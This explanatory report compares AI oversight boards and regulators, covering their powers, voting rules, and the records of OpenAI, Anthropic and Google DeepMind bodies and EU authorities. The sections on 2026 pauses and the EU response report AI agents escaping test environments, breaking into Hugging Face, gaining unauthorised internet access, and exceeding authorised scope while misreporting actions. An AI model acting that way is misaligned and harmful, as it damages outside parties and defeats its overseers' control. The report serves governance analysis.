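# Standing oversight boards for frontier AI: allocating limits, imposing sanctions or only advising

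## What an oversight board can be empowered to do, and how it decides

A standing oversight board is a permanent, multi-member body that reviews companies' conduct under a written mandate and a fixed rule for making decisions. Hospitals and universities have long used such boards to review research on human subjects, and others oversee banks, stockbrokers and fishing fleets. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has acquired its boards only recently. Some sit inside a single company, some belong to a government, and one proposed board would draw its funding from the whole industry. Because a standing board doesn't dissolve after examining one accident, as a committee of inquiry does, developers can expect it to review their next model as well as their last.

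The main argument for such a board starts from the fact that each of the handful of developers can slow its own work but not its rivals' (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). A developer that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world is no safer, because its rivals' models arrive anyway. More than a thousand employees of AI companies complained of the same pressure in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that limits on the rate of progress require coordination across the industry. Developers do sometimes slow down alone. Amodei wrote in a post, reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks,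 though this did not bind other developers.

Developers could agree privately to slow down, but rivals who jointly hold back a product risk trouble under competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) lists ways to reduce that risk. An agreement also needs somebody to check compliance, and what else it needs depends on why the developers race. If each would willingly slow down once it was sure the others were doing the same, a board that only inspects and reports might be enough. If a developer would rather push ahead while the others hold back, inspections and reports will not restrain it, and somebody has to be able to stop it or penalize it heavily enough to deter a breach.

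Instead of a board, some in the industry would prefer that companies get the engineering right themselves and answer questions from independent evaluators. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that bans superintelligent AI outright. Even under a ban, someone would have to decide, model by model, which systems it covers.

### Six powers, from advice to quotas

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it are split between companies, which build and decide, and independent evaluators, which can examine and warn. An oversight board could be given several powers between issuing a warning and ordering a stop, and two that go further than a stop.

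1. Advise. The board issues findings or recommendations that nobody has to follow. Microsoft set up its Aether Committee to advise the company's leadership on AI in this way.
2. Advise, with a duty to respond. The developer must accept a recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this, a record in which a laboratory answers each warning in writing and names whoever overrode it.
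3. Inspect and demand information. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, hold a power of this sort. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has begun working with them.
4. Delay or block. The board can hold up or forbid the training or release of a model, a power also called stop authority. Amodei's outline for legislation, as Common Dreams summarised it, would let the government block models that it deems unsafe, and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor.
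5. Sanction. The board imposes a cost after a breach, such as a fine, a suspension or the loss of a market. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body whose tests would begin as voluntary and later become a condition of deployment in the United States, so that a developer who refused them would lose that market.
6. Allocate limits. The board sets a total ceiling on an activity and divides it among those who carry it out. An AI version might cap the computing power that all developers together could spend on training in a year, and give each of them a share.

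The powers are ordered from weak to strong, but a board can hold a stronger one without the weaker ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a supervisor whose authority to stop work rests on a contract with the laboratory. The supervisor could forbid a training run above a stated computing threshold, or a release above a stated level of capability. If the laboratory went ahead anyway, the supervisor would have few ways to punish it. The laboratory could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to a jurisdiction that the contract does not reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore conclude that durable oversight needs a statute with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

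A regulator that can fine a developer but cannot block a release acts after harm has started, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once a developer has published them. A board with a veto but no right to inspect is hardly better off, because it can judge only what the developer chooses to show it.

Outside parties can fill some of these gaps. Courts or regulators might do so, as might insurers, investors and cloud providers, which could make supervision a condition of cover, funding and computing power. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds a whole set of institutions on control over access to the advanced chips that frontier training requires. A body that could withhold these chips would not need to collect fines to enforce its decisions.

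A board may also leave a power unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore ask for evidence that someone has exercised a stop or tested it under observation.

### Decision rules

Because a board has several members, it also needs a rule for turning their views into a decision. Six arrangements recur.

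| Rule | When a proposal passes | What one opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the votes favour it | Nothing, unless the vote is close |
| Supermajority | A larger stated share favours it, such as two thirds | Nothing alone, though a minority can block |
| Consensus | No member formally objects | Block it by objecting |
| Unanimity | Every member votes for it | Block it, even by abstaining |
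| Reverse consensus | It passes unless every member objects | Nothing, unless all the others object too |
| Objection procedure | The board adopts it under one of the rules above | Exempt itself, while the others stay bound |

Consensus and unanimity, often used as synonyms, differ in how they treat silence. Under the best-known definition, in the founding treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a decision is taken by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Any of the 166 members can therefore stop the rest, as Van den Bossche points out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*. A member who stays away or says nothing lets the proposal through, whereas under unanimity the same member would defeat it. Silence matters enough in practice that Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki devote an article, *Silence in WTO*, to its legal meaning. On an AI board,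 a company's delegate who did not want to defend a rival's model in public could let a stop pass by keeping quiet.

A consensus rule lets a few members block what many want. In February 2025 a small group of WTO members, including South Africa and Türkiye, blocked a request from 66 others to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into the organisation's rules. The South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that the WTO's rules of procedure can add notice periods or refer deadlocked matters elsewhere, but cannot alter the consensus standard, because it is set by the treaty, which takes precedence over them. If founders write consensus into an oversight board's charter, it is likely to be similarly hard to change later.

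### Why the default matters more than the rule

To tell whether a board will be strict, one has to know both its decision rule and what happens when it fails to decide.

When a board works by consensus, the outcome can depend on whether it needs consensus to stop a model or to release it. Suppose one member of a five-person board always sides with the developers and another always sides with caution. If the chair asks whether to stop a model, the first member objects, no decision passes and the model is released. If the chair asks whether to release it, the second member objects and the model is held back, even though the members, their opinions and the rule are the same. Mission controllers use the second arrangement before a rocket launch: they poll every station, and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

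A board can change its default outcome without changing its membership by using reverse consensus, under which a proposal passes unless every member objects. If the proposal is to stop a model, one cautious member can stop the model, just as if release had required consensus. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a ruling in a dispute took effect only if the parties adopted it by consensus, so the dissatisfied party could block it. The WTO reversed this rule, according to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2012), and its members now adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it. The body that adopts the rulings still takes other decisions by ordinary consensus under the WTO rules on disputes, so one board can use different defaults for different questions. An AI board with company delegates would have good reason to use reverse consensus for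 sanctions, because an accused company with a seat could veto its own punishment if penalties needed consensus.

Supermajority requirements also favor existing law, though less strongly, because it stands until someone assembles the required votes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says an AI bill needs 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto.

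A deadline can also set the default. Hassabis's plan would have companies submit models for review up to thirty days before release. An overworked board that missed its deadlines would let every model through if silence counted as clearance, and none if it counted as refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues combine the two defaults. A supervisor could impose an emergency stop, which would hold the model back for some days and then lapse unless an independent body extended it.

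*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents the most extreme version of the problem. It concerns devices that would enforce a set of rules on AI chips. The rules expire, and if every approver must consent to new ones, any single approver can halt the whole industry. One response is to accept this as desirable, because a technology with global consequences should advance only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Another is to let some number *k* of the *n* approvers decide. A state that disliked the new rules could then fall back on a more restrictive baseline set. Unlike an ordinary objection procedure, which lets the objector escape a limit that the others accept, this would subject the objector to tighter limits. Major states would probably refuse such an arrangement if it kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

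### Three kinds of trust

Even a board with ample powers and a sensible voting rule needs cooperation, which depends on three kinds of trust.

Each developer has to trust that its rivals are keeping to the same limits. Inspection can replace some of that trust. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, expects voluntary standards to work better once permanent evaluators can verify them. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a rule from treaty law, under which the stops would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that no laboratory would be bound before the others.

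A developer may be confident that its rivals are honest and still fear that the board will leak its secrets or stop its model on thin evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Secure premises address the risk of leaks. To address the fear of arbitrary stops, the board needs published standards of evidence and a right to a quick appeal.

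The public has to trust the board to act for people who have no seat on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed to slow a race his own company was winning. Nguyen and colleagues' closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public confidence in the 2008 crisis. Nguyen and colleagues also expect the public to distrust a body that measures only the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, and leaves out jobs, privacy and inequality. This prediction is plausible but untested, because the body does not exist yet.

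Secrecy reassures developers but can weaken public trust by leaving people uninformed. As a compromise, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the supervisor the full record of each decision and the public a summary, with a stated reason and period for anything withheld.

### The terms on which a board holds its powers

Two boards with the same stop authority will behave differently if a company can dismiss the members of one of them. Any comparison of boards should therefore cover not only their formal powers but also who appoints the members, who can remove them, who funds the board, what it may see and what it may publish.

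Rosenbacke and colleagues specify most of these for a small body that would judge laboratories' public answers about who holds control. It would have five to seven members, none representing a laboratory or fund it judges. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A pooled levy would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. This requires at least five contributors, and because there are few frontier developers, the plan also draws on large investors. The body would publish each organisation's reply beside its own finding, but it would have no power to stop anything and would not inspect models. The proposal is untried, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

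The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, is the model for Hassabis's plan. It takes industry money but requires its public governors to outnumber the industry's. Critics still worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes AI companies granting evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator therefore has reason to consider how a report might affect future access.

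### Four kinds of evidence

The charters and records of AI bodies show what a board may do and, where it publishes its cases, what it has done. They cannot show what the developer would have done without the board, and the records are short. Formal theory can prove what follows from a voting rule or a penalty when the members have certain aims and information, but it cannot establish whether real developers have those aims.

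Controlled experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect because researchers randomly assign groups to different rules and can attribute differences in behaviour to those rules. But the participants are usually individuals playing for small sums over a short time, and a company deciding about a model worth billions may behave differently.

Boards in other fields make decisions with real stakes, and some have decades of data. But comparing them is difficult, since a strong board may succeed because its industry was already willing to be governed, or because the thing it governs is easy to count. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from quarantine to bank supervision, and call them "principles, not proof". Each dealt with something slower than frontier AI, mostly within one country, and none had to check a system that might understand the check and plan around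 it.

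## Boards inside AI companies: their charters and their record

The boards with the closest view of frontier models are inside the companies that build them. OpenAI has a committee of directors who can halt a release, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and Google DeepMind has councils run by its own executives. Two older boards, at Google and at the police-equipment maker Axon, could only advise, and both broke up amid public disputes.

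| Body | Who appoints its members | Strongest formal power | Who can override it | Decision it is known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Halting a release | The nonprofit's board, by changing the committee's mandate | None made public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Electing and removing company directors | A large supermajority of shareholders | Who sits on Anthropic's board |
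| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Management | Approving plans to handle dangerous capabilities | Google's senior management | None made public |
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Google | Advising | Google | None, because it never met |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Advising | Axon | Face recognition on police body cameras |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

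When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI reconstituted it without him that September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All four were OpenAI directors, and they gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. That wording left unclear whether they could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release.

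The committee gets much of its information from management. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Leadership then briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Committee members also meet safety staff and receive reports after a release, but the 2024 terms do not give them their own testers.

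OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that can sell shares to investors but commits to a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had to decide whether to object, and both used that leverage to protect OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything its directors regularly receive. The committee can demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority.

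The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

Neither attorney general's published terms settle whether a model can be released if the committee cannot reach a decision. California's memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but it also describes a power to halt. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press interview with Kolter, so it could split two against two. A tie would block a release that needed the committee's approval, but would allow it if the committee had to vote to halt it.

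The committee is also only partly independent of the company. Most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general asked only that at least two directors, including Kolter, serve solely on the nonprofit's board within a year. The others could have to review decisions against the nonprofit's mission after helping to make them as company directors.

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The committee has published nothing that would refute him. When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee never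 intervenes or privately obtains changes before each launch.

### The dismissal of November 2023

Weissman's claim has one exception. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of its six members made the decision: D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They had the legal authority to dismiss him, but within five days Altman had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

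The directors could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI depended on its staff, who could leave, and on money and computing power from Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. If they had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty organisation while its former staff built similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's charter did not apply.

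The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Their public statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees and investors could see what they would lose from the dismissal but could not judge the reasons for it. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the decision had not arisen from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode tested the power to dismiss a chief executive and only indirectly the power to stop a model.

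The 2023 dismissal still matters to the committee because the people who defeated the board then would also lose money from a long halt. A halt is easier to sustain than a dismissal, since it leaves management in place and may last only a few weeks. The committee also has a written mandate, which the 2023 directors lacked, and two attorneys general know about it and can ask questions about it. However, neither attorney general can stop the staff from leaving. The affair also reshaped the organisation the committee now oversees. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's whole restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return.

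### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and once withheld a new model. The first pause came after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can use tools and act on their own) escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

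OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its risk framework. It confirmed that rating in September in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. Days later, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

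The people who explained these decisions were all managers. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the August pause as a step the company had taken. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president, explained how long researchers would have to wait before resuming work. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers.

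None of these accounts mentions the Safety and Security Committee. They suggest that management decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't prove that it acted alone, because executives may announce a decision that the directors required. The public record doesn't show whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it, or heard about it afterwards.

The committee's express power clearly covered withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether it covers the training pauses is less clear, because California's memorandum names a halt to release as the most severe measure and mentions development only when describing the processes the committee oversees. To stop a training run, the committee might have to rely on its approval right, whose details the memorandum leaves to a separate contract.

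OpenAI has therefore shown that it can stop when its managers think it should, even when that means losing time and money. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for evidence of a stop that someone has exercised or tested under observation. The evidence for a board would have to be stricter, showing that it had held back a model that management wanted to release. No such case at OpenAI is public.

Some of the stops in 2026 happened too fast for a committee to decide on them. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Directors with other jobs can't watch for such alerts, but they can set the rules for the people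 who do and decide when the work may restart.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the committee's protections, sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that OpenAI had told his office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta proves them, they will also reflect badly on the committee, because its mandate was to oversee the safety and security processes that he says failed.

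### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of the company's directors but has no direct power over its models. According to Anthropic, the Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, who use a special class of stock to select and remove a portion of the board that grows over time to a majority. To stop the release of a model they thought too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board or change the management.

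A sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to the company's 2023 announcement. The required majority rises as the Trust's power grows. Such a clause is reasonable in an untested design, since the trustees might turn out to be incompetent and nobody else could remove them. But the announcement doesn't give the percentages, so outsiders can't work out which investors could together strip the Trust of its powers.

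The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic announced that they had appointed Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. In January 2026, they added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California (Anthropic, 2026). They have also used their power over the company's board, for example to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis (*Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*).

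Cuéllar stepped down after a short time to take a job at Anthropic, which said that the Trust would select his replacement in the usual way. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, a rule against trustees holding a financial interest in Anthropic is less effective if they can later work there, because a trustee who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid quarrels with management. A waiting period, like those many governments impose on departing regulators, would reduce this problem.

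The Trust announces its appointments but not its deliberations. It has changed who sits on Anthropic's board, a larger effect than any publicly known from OpenAI's committee, but no public account describes it removing a director or altering a decision about a model. It also has not faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. If Anthropic's board dismissed its chief executive, and employees and investors sided with the chief executive, the trustees would have the same difficulty as OpenAI's directors did.

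### Google DeepMind's safety councils

At Google DeepMind, safety review is part of management. Senior executives chair its Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research and projects against Google's published AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when tests show that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. The two councils are among the bodies that may review and approve the plan.

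The company publishes the framework and reports on its models, but not the councils' votes or disagreements. Council members are not independent of the company, and the framework doesn't protect them from senior managers who want to overrule them. They can still influence the laboratory's daily work, because an executive who hears a serious objection in a council meeting can often use her ordinary authority to delay the project. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

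### Two advisory boards that collapsed

In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council a little over a week after announcing it, before it had met. The company had chosen the members without first getting its staff to agree, and it could close the council at will because the council had no charter or legal form separate from Google.

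The board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras, lasted longer and had some success. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on its cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

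The resignations succeeded where the vote had failed because they publicly embarrassed the company. But members can resign only once, and Axon lost most of the people who might have objected the next time. Axon's record also shows how advice can succeed on one product and fail on another under the same charter. In 2019 Axon gave up little by following the board, but in 2022 its chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted the product and believed it would save lives.

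### Designing a better internal board

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier took such failures as a starting point in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They set out choices for a company to work through and don't claim that one design suits every company. The choices are what the board should be responsible for, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether they should be binding, and what resources it needs. The board might advise the directors, oversee model releases, review how the company manages risk, or hear from whistleblowers.

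The proposal's questions about legal structure and resources matter most for the cases above. A company can place a board in a separate legal entity with its own money, as Meta did with the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions, which makes the board harder to close than Google's council was. A board with binding powers can still fail if it lacks the staff and information to use them, which is a fair worry about OpenAI's committee. The proposal is analysis rather than evidence, since no company has tested these options against each other. It also predates OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, in which the directors had clear formal power but the employees and the main investor still prevailed.

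### The case for keeping the board inside the company

An internal board can see more than an outsider. Kolter can attend OpenAI's board meetings and receive the board's papers, whereas an outside assessor usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show, although embedded evaluators may narrow the gap. An internal board can also act sooner than a regulator, which may need weeks to gather information and give the company a hearing, and a model can reach millions of users in that time. Because the board's members owe the company confidentiality, staff can show them a dangerous capability or an unreleased design without fear that the details will reach rivals or attackers. These advantages help explain why the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 also includes a board committee.

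Confidentiality, though, keeps the public from crediting a committee for its decisions, as Kolter's refusal to answer showed. Some months after each release, a committee could publish whether it had required any changes, without revealing the technical details. This would give OpenAI's committee an answer to Weissman.

Dependence on the company is harder to remedy. An internal board gets its information and often its members from the company, which may also be able to rewrite the board's mandate. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's Trust reduce some of this dependence, but neither removes the commercial pressure on the company. Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, described that pressure in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said that all the leading companies say they want to build AI responsibly, but with a competitor close behind,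 the question is whether the public can trust them to weigh the risks as it would. Even an internal board that earned this trust would bind only its own company, and its directors would have to defend a long halt to employees and investors while rivals carried on.

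## Public regulators and government panels: who can block a model or fine its developer

A government can bind every developer that sells in its territory, but governments have rarely given their strongest powers to a board. Their AI expert panels and committees mostly advise, and any power to stop a model or fine its developer belongs to an executive authority, such as the European Commission or the US Secretary of Commerce. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

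| Authority | Can it demand information? | Can it block a model? | Can it fine a developer? | Use against frontier developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests |
| US Commerce Department | Not under the voluntary review scheme | Through export licences, on disputed legal grounds | Only for breaches of export controls | An 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models |
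| US Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | None |
| California | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Not yet, though an expert panel proposes it | Up to $1 million per violation | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| New York | Similar, from January 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Australia's planned regulator | Proposed | Not announced | Proposed, amount undecided | None |

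### The European Union: from an alert to an order

The EU's AI Act gives the tasks of raising an alarm and acting on it to different bodies. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts, most of them academics, to the Act's Scientific Panel. They serve for 24 months in a personal capacity, according to the Commission, and can be reappointed. The AI Board represents the member states, and an Advisory Forum represents industry, civil society and academia. All three bodies are advisory, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

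If the Panel came to fear a particular model, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The Panel votes on what the Act calls a qualified alert. Under the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members must support it. With all 60 seats filled that means 31 votes, so an expert who stays away has the same effect as one who votes against.
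2. The Panel sends the alert to the AI Office with its facts and reasons. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's text, the Panel must have reason to suspect either a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk, which trigger the Act's stricter duties.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, and may then use its powers to assess the matter.
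4. It can request documents and other information from the developer. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, the Panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request when the experts need the information for their own work.
5. If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It must first consult the AI Board. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, including members of the Panel, and to request access to the model and even its source code.
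6. The Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, according to *Article 93* in the European Commission's text.

The weak point is the word "may" in the third step. Article 90 sets the Commission no deadline and doesn't oblige it to act on an alert or to publish its reasons for doing nothing. The Panel's alert is therefore only advice. The AI Board has little more power, since the Commission must inform or consult it but can go ahead against its wishes. One advantage is that a government can't use its seat on the Board to veto an investigation into a national company it wants to protect. The Commission can also open an inquiry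 without waiting for the Panel.

The Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses. The wording also gives the Commission considerable discretion. It needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand measures against a systemic risk, but it can demand a withdrawal if it merely finds the step "necessary and appropriate". A developer's lawyers would certainly contest that phrase.

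The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of turnover is larger above that level. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Act sets higher fines for forbidden practices. For AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which the EU banned from 2 December, the maximum is 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Whether fines of this size deter developers also depends on how likely the Commission is to discover a breach.

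### What Brussels has done with its powers

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far it has publicly used only the mildest, requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered the security, external evaluation and post-release monitoring of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

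By then the Commission was also asking about the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, but the Commission has not announced any alert from the panel.

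On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already called the matter an investigation, but Virkkunen described opening investigations as something the Commission could still do. The Commission has announced no evaluation, market restriction or fine against a frontier developer.

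Still, the Commission's position has improved since the spring. In May it depended on developers' goodwill to see their models. OpenAI had offered access to one, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access. Staffing may now limit it more than its legal powers do. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that holds the new powers, which may be enough to send out questionnaires, but testing several frontier models at once would take far more work.

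### Models that have not reached the market

The escapes also exposed a dispute about whether the AI Act covers models in testing, which some lawyers argue fall under its research exemption. The duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the internal model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official read the Act more broadly, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

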